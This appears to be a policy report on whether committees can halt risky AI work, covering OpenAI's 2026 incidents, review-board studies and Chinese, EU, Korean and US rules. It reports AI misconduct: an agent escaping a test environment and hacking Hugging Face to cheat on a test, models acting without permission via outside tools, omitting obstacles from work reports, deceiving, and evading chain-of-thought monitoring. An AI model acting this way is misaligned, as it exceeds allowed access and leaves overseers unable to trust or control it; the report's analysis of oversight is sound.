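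Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use people for new and complicated problems, but according to the documents it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Automation could help if it gave reviewers more time for hard cases. But a human reviewer can ask an awkward question that is not on the form, and may notice when a team has described a risky feature as routine. Meta was already under a federal order to review the privacy risks of new products, so a legal duty to review does not guarantee that a person does it.

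### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test of its hacking skills. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Altman about the incident. Their letter, which relies largely on press reports, says that OpenAI did not know the agent had escaped until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. It also lists earlier warning signs, including cases in which monitoring systems had stopped working because they had been disconnected.

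The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI keep its records of this and any earlier incidents and make sure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing. They also demanded that it stop a certain kind of advanced hacking test "unless and until" it showed that it could run such tests in a controlled and responsible way.

The demand to stop testing is a small example of precaution because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it came after the harm, in a letter rather than a court order, and the attorneys general said only that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws.

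OpenAI publicly answered some of the criticism in *Path to Astra*, saying that later testing led it to believe the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. This is reassuring about the products, but the test had run without some of those safeguards. The company also paused training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the highest-risk workloads. The new monitoring system has several stages and automatically escalates possible problems.

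The letter does not mention OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or its Safety and Security Committee, so it doesn't show whether either had reviewed the plan for the test. OpenAI's records may eventually show this, because the attorneys general told the company to keep any document about oversight of its tests and any complaint or recommendation about adding safeguards to them. If a committee warned about such tests and executives went ahead, the warning should be among those documents. If no committee saw the plan, the failure would instead be a lack of review, which is common at companies that concentrate on reviewing releases.

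### The dispute over the preparedness team

According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company divided this work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

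An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's article acknowledges that its publisher should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

Both sides describe specialists working in different areas, and they disagree mainly about whether those specialists still form a team. This matters because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from reports that staff prepare. A single team is more likely to notice when two moderate risks combine into a serious one, for example if a model is fairly good at both hacking and hiding its actions. But specialists who work closely with the engineers may find problems sooner. If Jain brings their findings together, the committees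 may have lost little, but they would then rely heavily on one executive.

### The slowdown of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August, telling Axios that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks, according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026).

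There was real pressure to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safeguards were strong enough for it to keep going, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after it announced the slowdown. By then it had decided that the model reached the Critical threshold and had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It gave a smaller group access to the most advanced cyber abilities. This is roughly what OpenAI's safety framework requires, so the slowdown is some evidence that the framework affects decisions, but not that a committee forced the company to do anything.

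### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, and OpenAI found high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jain telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had got worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it did poorly on alignment tests, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

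The decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the model sound exciting, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI probably gave up something it wanted. But its commercial and safety interests overlapped, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product for most customers.

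It is still unclear from the published accounts who made the decision, or how. Ray, Reece and Jackson attribute it to OpenAI as a company. Jain explained the reasons for the decision but did not necessarily make it. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against release, and Altman or someone he designated could have agreed. Altman could also have decided against the group's advice, or the staff could have withdrawn the model before the group voted. It is even possible that the directors on the Safety and Security Committee used their power to delay the release.

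If the committee had blocked a model that Altman wanted to release, the case would be the best evidence so far that a company committee can stop a frontier developer. If Altman and the staff agreed, it shows only that OpenAI's executives sometimes choose caution. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said outsiders needed a way to find out how companies make such choices. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but that governments should make such decisions because a rival might be less careful.

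OpenAI has been clearer about another delay. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Altman announced the company would postpone a model whose weights anyone could download, because it needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released the model that August and explained in an accompanying document that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold. The company could have published a similar note about GPT-6.1 Astra.

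### What OpenAI released next

OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model and try to fix the problems. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

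These results suggest that "the bar" may be close to the performance of the previous model, though OpenAI has not said so. Such a standard can stop a model that is clearly worse than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, but it does not establish that the predecessor was safe enough. On the day OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the institute's researchers were still concerned.

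Mowshowitz also argues that similar scores can hide a decline. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests may be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A committee that compares each model only with the one before it could approve a long series without noticing that the tests had become less informative.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

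The three safety researchers who protested to OpenAI's oversight bodies in October 2026 had lost their jobs the week before. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. They did not claim that OpenAI had dismissed them for criticizing its safety work. They denied leaking information about new model designs to a news site and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Wang still had access to an executive's inbox after helping with recruitment, and had opened a sensitive email there. According to the letter, she had asked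 for that access to end, and she reported the mistake within minutes.

The letter gives only the employees' side. Their denials suggest that the dispute concerned confidentiality and contacts with outsiders, and a company can have good reasons to enforce rules about both. But the three say that OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation, and that senior people knew about and supported Balesni's discussions with other companies. If so, their colleagues may well have trouble working out what the rules allow.

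They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to state clearly how staff may work with safety organizations. OpenAI has since partly met the first request with its embedded assessments.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, the letter matters for the committees' work. If employees think they could be fired for speaking up, the Safety and Security Committee may hear only what management chooses to report. The power to delay releases does not protect employees who raise concerns.

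### What people inside companies say

Interviews can uncover routine decisions that never reach the news. For their study of algorithm review boards, Hadley and colleagues contacted 35 people, partly through two conferences and other participants. They interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023, for 30 to 60 minutes each, and kept the people and their organizations anonymous.

Eight of the 17 said that their organization had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Four of these boards were in health, two in finance, one in government and one in technology. Five boards, all in health or finance, could decide whether a project went ahead, but the technology company's board could not.

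The boards differed in how long they took, what they reviewed and how they made decisions. In finance, a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly, while a complicated one took between two weeks and a month. At one health organization, approval could take over a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks. Some boards examined every algorithm, while others read only the documentation or reviewed a project when its developers asked. One health board needed a unanimous vote, another needed a majority, and at a third the two chairs decided.

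Interviewees most often said that review worked when it was part of something the organization already did, such as a bank's system for managing risk (ten of 17). Six mentioned support from leaders, six mentioned developers who were open to review, and six mentioned an existing culture of following regulations. One said of leaders, roughly, "If your boss cares, you care." That regulatory culture may explain why the boards with real power were in health and finance, where regulators had already accustomed staff to asking permission. A committee like a bank's might achieve much less in a technology company without that culture.

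Money was the most common obstacle. Thirteen interviewees described a conflict between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people in their organizations thought review caused delays or lost income. Six said it was hard to hold anyone responsible, especially where the board could not stop a project. Some also worried that companies would cut review staff in a downturn. These staff are easy to cut because their best work, preventing harm, leaves no visible result.

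The study by Hadley and colleagues shows what participants thought made the boards effective, but not whether the boards reduced harm. The organizations mostly counted reviews, approvals or overdue problems, and one finance board measured its success by the absence of public failures. The sample was also small, and people who attend conferences on fairness in AI probably care more than most about review.

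Other interview studies suggest that technology companies have similar problems. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry and found that many companies dealt with problems only after they arose. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention when their companies were focused on launching products. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships they relied on, and raising a concern could put their careers at risk. Neither study shows how often a committee with formal power loses a dispute, but both suggest why many concerns might never reach a committee.

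### Why the public record is misleading

The known cases became public in different ways, which affects how much anyone can learn from them.

| Case | Formal power | What the reviewers decided | What management did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Advice only | Nothing | Dissolved the council | Google announced it |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Advice only | Voted 8 to 4 against a drone trial | Announced drones for schools, then paused after resignations | Members resigned publicly |
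| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board, 2022 | Prior approval | Had no chance to decide | Microsoft ran the test anyway | A former employee told a newspaper |
| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | Dismissed Altman | Took him back within five days | OpenAI announced it |
| Meta's product reviews, 2025 | Approval before launch | No single decision | Planned to automate most reviews | Internal documents leaked |
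| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Staff group advises; directors can delay | Unknown | Did not release the model | Press report, which OpenAI confirmed |

A company has little reason to announce that its committee refused a project, since doing so would reveal to competitors what it was working on and might alarm customers. But when executives overrule a committee, somebody is often angry enough to talk about it. The public therefore probably hears about a larger share of committees' failures than of their successes.

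The cases that become public could give a very misleading picture of how often executives overrule a committee. Suppose a committee refuses 20 projects in a year, and executives accept 18 of the refusals and overrule two. If one accepted refusal and one overruled refusal become public, an outsider might think that executives overrule half of the committee's refusals, when they actually overrule one in ten.

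Other biases in the evidence favor the committees. Companies can choose to publicize the refusals that make them look responsible, as the ethics chiefs did when they spoke to Reuters. Employees who leak information risk their jobs, so some failures presumably stay secret. If a committee approves something it should have refused and nobody objects, there is no dispute to leak.

These cases therefore cannot show how often company committees succeed. It is easier to show that a particular committee lacked the final say. Axon's board may have won many arguments in private, but after it voted against a drone trial, the chief executive still announced something more ambitious. Even a long list of accepted refusals would not prove that a committee's decisions were binding unless executives had wanted to go ahead in some of those cases.

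Companies could fix much of this fairly easily. Each year, a developer could publish how many projects its committee reviewed, refused and delayed, and how often executives overruled it. For a decision as important as the one about GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer could also say who made the recommendation and who made the final choice. The report would reveal few trade secrets, and the company could leave out details until a project was over. An outside evaluator would still need to compare the figures with the committee's minutes, because a company that overruled its committee would have an obvious reason to describe the disagreement as something else.

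## Governments that have required review committees

A developer can close or bypass a committee it set up, unless a law prevents it. China has gone furthest towards such a law, requiring some AI developers to have an ethics committee and to get approval before they start certain projects. Two US states have secured powers for OpenAI's safety committee by agreement with the company. The European Union and South Korea have milder rules.

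### China's 2023 measures

China's main rules on ethics review are in the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which the Ministry of Science and Technology issued jointly with nine other bodies. Despite the word "trial", the measures have been in force since 1 December 2023.

The measures cover research on people and animals, and other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Unlike the Common Rule, they can apply to a model that a company trains with its own money.

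Under Article 4, universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies must set up a committee if they work in areas such as medicine or AI and their research is ethically "sensitive". Other organizations may set one up if they need it. The measures do not define "sensitive", so an AI company may be able to argue that it needs no committee of its own. If one of its projects needed review, the company would have to commission another organization's committee to review it.

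A committee must have at least seven members, two more than the minimum for an American research ethics board. The members must include scientific experts, people with a background in ethics or law, both men and women, and people from other organizations. The measures do not set a minimum number of outsiders or specify who appoints the members, so a company could probably fill most of the seats with its own staff.

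At least five members must attend a full meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision. A project therefore needs four votes if five members attend, while two can be enough on the smallest American board.

The applicant must describe the project's possible ethical risks and the plans for controlling them and responding to emergencies. The committee then judges whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits. For AI, it also considers whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. The measures have no equivalent of the American rule that boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results.

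The committee should normally decide within 30 days of accepting an application, but it can take longer in special circumstances. It can approve the project, require changes or refuse, and must give reasons for a refusal. An applicant can appeal, but only to the same committee. Approved projects normally get another review at least once a year, and the committee can suspend or end them.

No article expressly bars executives from overruling the committee, whereas section 46.112 of the US Common Rule does. But Article 47 makes it a violation to carry out a project without the required approval or to obstruct a review, so on paper the effect is much the same. Committee members can also face penalties for helping to falsify documents or neglecting their duties.

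### The second review by outside experts

Some projects need a second approval after the organization's own committee has approved them. The organization must apply to a provincial authority or the ministry in charge of its industry. The authority convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the committee that approved the project. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on its opinion. The authority should normally reply within 30 days, and the committee then makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion. If the project goes ahead, the committee reviews it at least every six months.

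The 2023 list has seven kinds of work. Four are in biology and medicine, such as basic research that alters the genes of human embryos. The other three cover or may cover AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion or steer social awareness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

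This list probably covers a chatbot that millions of people consult about the news, because the chatbot could influence public opinion, but it does not clearly cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The government can add to the list, but the current version gives more weight to political influence than most Western proposals for precautionary review do.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes a similar point about a later draft, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to CSET, the committees must confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". A committee with these aims might refuse a model because its output criticizes the government, and that refusal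 would have little to do with protecting people from harm.

### The 2026 measures for AI

The ministry, nine other regulators and two national associations published that draft for comment in August 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The ministry adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published it at the start of April. The final measures took effect immediately, again on a trial basis.

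In an unofficial translation of China's new rules on AI ethics review, Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures, so a company's duty to form an ethics committee still depends on whether its research is sensitive. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the commentary that includes the translation, states more broadly that all companies that develop AI must now form these committees.

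The new measures mostly add detail. Applicants must describe their algorithms, where their data came from, how they will test the system and who is likely to use it. The committee considers, among other things, whether users can control the system and intervene in it, whether there is a plan to monitor it continuously, and whether the developer keeps good enough logs to trace what went wrong. These are sensible questions about an AI agent, but the measures do not set a level of risk at which the committee must refuse an application.

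A company without a suitable committee can now use an "ethics review and service center". These centres may help small companies that can't find seven qualified people. But as with American commercial boards, a developer that can choose between several centres may pick the most lenient. The measures offer some protection, since the authorities supervise the centres and no centre may carry out both the first and the second review of the same project.

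The list for the second review has the same three AI items as before, but Article 26 may exempt many of the systems on it. China already requires registration or approval for various generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. If those procedures include ethical requirements, a developer may not need the expert panel's review. A public chatbot could therefore avoid that review even though it can influence public opinion. The government would still have some check on the chatbot because companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, according to Geopolitechs.

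### Whether China enforces its rules

In China, an organization must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, so the authorities should at least know which committees exist. If a project is on the second-review list, the organization must also register it within 30 days of approval. Each year, the organization must report on the committee's work by 31 March.

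Each organization has the main responsibility for investigating its own violations, but a higher authority takes over if the organization itself is under suspicion. Neither set of measures specifies its own fines. The 2026 text refers to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

There is no widely known case of a committee refusing an AI project under these measures, or of a developer being penalized for skipping the review. This is weak evidence that refusals don't happen, because the measures require organizations to report to the government but don't require anyone to publish decisions. American boards don't publish most of their refusals either, but American regulators have publicly suspended research at a major university, and GAO has tested boards with a fake product. Without comparable evidence from China, it's hard to know whether its committees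 restrain developers or mainly produce paperwork.

### The conditions on OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California gained influence over OpenAI because it began as a charity. OpenAI set up its nonprofit in Delaware in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. In October 2025, after long negotiations, both agreed not to object to a revised plan, on certain conditions.

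Under the most important condition, the Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) may go further. OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit and the company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. OpenAI's published frameworks do not require the committee to approve each release. If the contract does, OpenAI has a form of prior approval, but the contract may only let the committee object.

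Outsiders can't easily tell which is true. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that a non-public document from September 2024 apparently describes the committee's earlier powers. The coalition, which had opposed OpenAI's original plan, still considered the approval right the most important improvement on that plan.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information its directors regularly get. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI also had a year to find at least one more director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

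Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met this last requirement about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year. He and Kolter were then the only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards have to disregard the share price whenever they discuss safety, which is difficult. The nonprofit also gains from the company's success, because it received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed.

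The *OpenAI Report Card* also claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to give the committee enough staff, but the memorandum contains no such requirement. It does let the nonprofit ask the company for employees and other resources free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the committee could probably get more help if the board wanted it to.

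### What the states can enforce

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the company. The state can hire experts to examine these changes at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

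OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require the state's approval. To stop a change, the attorney general would have to go to court or persuade OpenAI to drop it.

Challenging the committee for doing nothing would be even harder. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the states could in principle intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, since that would breach the directors' duty to the mission. The states would need evidence of the commercial motive, and a court might well hesitate to overrule directors who had discussed the risk and judged it acceptable.

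People disagreed from the start about whether the arrangement would restrain OpenAI. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford University, told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI could answer him by disclosing whether the committee has ever halted a model.

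The Hugging Face incident happened about nine months after the agreement. The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented it, because the agents escaped during a test, but the committee is also supposed to oversee how OpenAI develops models. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. Delaware had also done so by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

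California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

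The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which the state could also use against an ordinary company. But such suits usually come after something has gone wrong. The states gained a say in OpenAI's committee beforehand only because a charity controlled the business and wanted to restructure it. No charity controls Google, Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic, so the attorneys general can't require safety committees at those companies in the same way.

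### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary companies but does not require them to get a committee's approval. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

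Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer should assign oversight of systemic risk to a committee of its board, such as the risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. A smaller company can assign it to one director. The committee oversees the company's process for managing risk, but the code does not require it to vote on each model. Developers must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead, using criteria they set themselves.

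The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test a model. A developer can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators report what they find but cannot block a release. The developer sends a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office, but doesn't have to wait for the office to approve it.

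### EU research funding

The EU has stricter requirements for research it funds. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, must assess the ethical issues in their own proposals, and the application form has a section on AI. The Commission or another funding body then screens the proposals with the help of ethics experts. Proposals that raise serious or complex issues get a fuller assessment.

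The experts can clear a project, set conditions or find it ethically unacceptable. The programme's rules require the funder to reject an unacceptable project, or to end it if the problem emerges later. Where national law requires approval from a local ethics committee, the researchers must get it before starting the relevant work.

The EU's review resembles the Stanford review, but it is based on legislation and allows outright refusal. Like the Common Rule, it does not cover frontier developers that use their own money.

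### South Korea's optional committees

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets companies, universities and research institutes set up AI ethics committees. A committee can check whether the organization follows ethical principles, look into safety and human rights, and train staff. Its members can't all be the same sex, and they must include people from outside the organization.

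Because the law uses the word "may", a company can choose not to have a committee. The law also lets each organization decide how its committee works, so the committee need not have the power to refuse anything. The provision might encourage a few hesitant companies to set up committees, but they could have done so without it.

### Which comes nearest to precautionary review

| | China | Conditions on OpenAI | EU code | EU research funding | South Korea |
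|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a law require the review? | Yes, for AI work with ethical risks | An agreement under charity law, for one company | The Act requires risk assessment; the code is voluntary | Yes, for EU-funded projects | No |
| Does it come before the activity? | Yes | Before release, but perhaps only if the committee objects | Yes, but the developer assesses itself | Yes, with later checks | The organization decides |
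| Are the reviewers independent? | Some outsiders; a separate panel for listed projects | Chair is not on the company's board; most nonprofit directors are | Directors or an independent body; external evaluators | Experts who work for the funder, not the applicant | Some outsiders |
| What standard applies? | Risks reasonable in relation to benefits | The mission, not profits | The developer's own criteria | EU ethical principles and law | Ethical principles |
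| Can anyone overrule them? | Not the company, on paper | Not the company's management | The code does not forbid it | Not the applicant | The organization decides |
| Who checks the reviewers? | Ministries and provincial authorities | Attorneys general and courts | The EU's AI Office | The Commission | Nobody has to |

China's second expert review is the closest to precautionary review of company AI. The developer must justify the project to people outside the company before starting, and is not allowed to proceed without approval. Reviews for EU research funding use more clearly independent reviewers from the first stage, but they don't cover the companies that build most frontier models.

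The differences would matter for a model with hacking skills like Astra's. A Chinese developer would probably need its own committee's approval to build one. It would need the outside panel's approval only if the authorities treated the model as a highly autonomous decision-making system that posed safety risks, or thought it could sway public opinion. In the EU, the developer would have to show that it had assessed the danger, but could then decide for itself whether to release the model. A South Korean developer would not need a committee at all. At OpenAI, Kolter's committee could halt the release.

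## Why most governments have not required them

No American or EU law requires a company to get a committee's approval before it trains or releases a general-purpose AI model. Lawmakers have proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model, and in 2026 the US government held back models from two companies without any new law.

### American policy up to 2025

In January 2020, the White House budget office published a draft memorandum on AI regulation that told federal agencies to "avoid a precautionary approach" that set an impossibly high standard. The final version, published that November, kept the warning and added that such an approach could undermine American leadership in AI. Although the warning applied only to impossibly high standards, which hardly anyone defends, a cautious official would probably have read it as a warning against milder forms of precaution too.

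*Institutional Review Boards for Artificial Intelligence?* (Moses, 2021) quotes the draft and argues for almost the reverse. Moses proposes a law requiring any company with a new AI product to get approval from a local board of experts and community members that is independent of the government, but no federal law has followed.

California came closer to a binding rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that used a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a similar disaster. It would have judged that risk itself, without needing an official's approval in advance, and the state could have sued if it judged wrongly.

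California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the milder transparency law that OpenAI's governance framework is meant to satisfy. It left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. The law is still in force and also protects employees who report risks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*.

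By late 2025 at least 38 states had some kind of AI law. That December President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state rules stricter than his administration wanted. In it, he told his advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override those rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

### Executive Order 14409

The administration became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the FDA's approval of medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump was due to sign an order with only voluntary measures on 21 May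 in front of technology executives, but the White House called off the ceremony at the last minute.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to help decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

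Under section 3(c) of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic took the models offline. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

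Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached a similar conclusion. Two cases in one month are little basis for calling something a system. Still, a developer that has watched a rival lose its best product will probably agree to the next request, so "voluntary" doesn't describe its position very well.

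The framework the order called for has not made the rules clearer. The administration finished it by early August but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen and edited a draft (Fortune, 2026). Officials discussed it with more than ten companies on 4 August and said it would not cover open-weight models for now, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* ("White House calls AI giants to a closed-door meeting", 2026). Five Democratic senators asked how the government decides that a model threatens national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

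This arrangement includes a research ethics board's power to hold things up, which is the part companies find hardest to accept, but lacks a board's published criteria. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's post, nobody knew in June 2026 what a developer had to do to satisfy the government, and apparently the government didn't know either.

### Bills in Congress and California

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to put early access into law. His Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A second Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require 45 days' access before release. Early access would give officials time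 to examine a model, but access alone would not let them block its release.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Cruz had meanwhile been negotiating his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. It was bolder than Warner's in one respect. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters account of the draft, the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court.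 The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

As reported, the draft did not require prior approval, since a developer could presumably release a model unless the government objected. Some of the burden would shift to the developer only if the secretary demanded proof.

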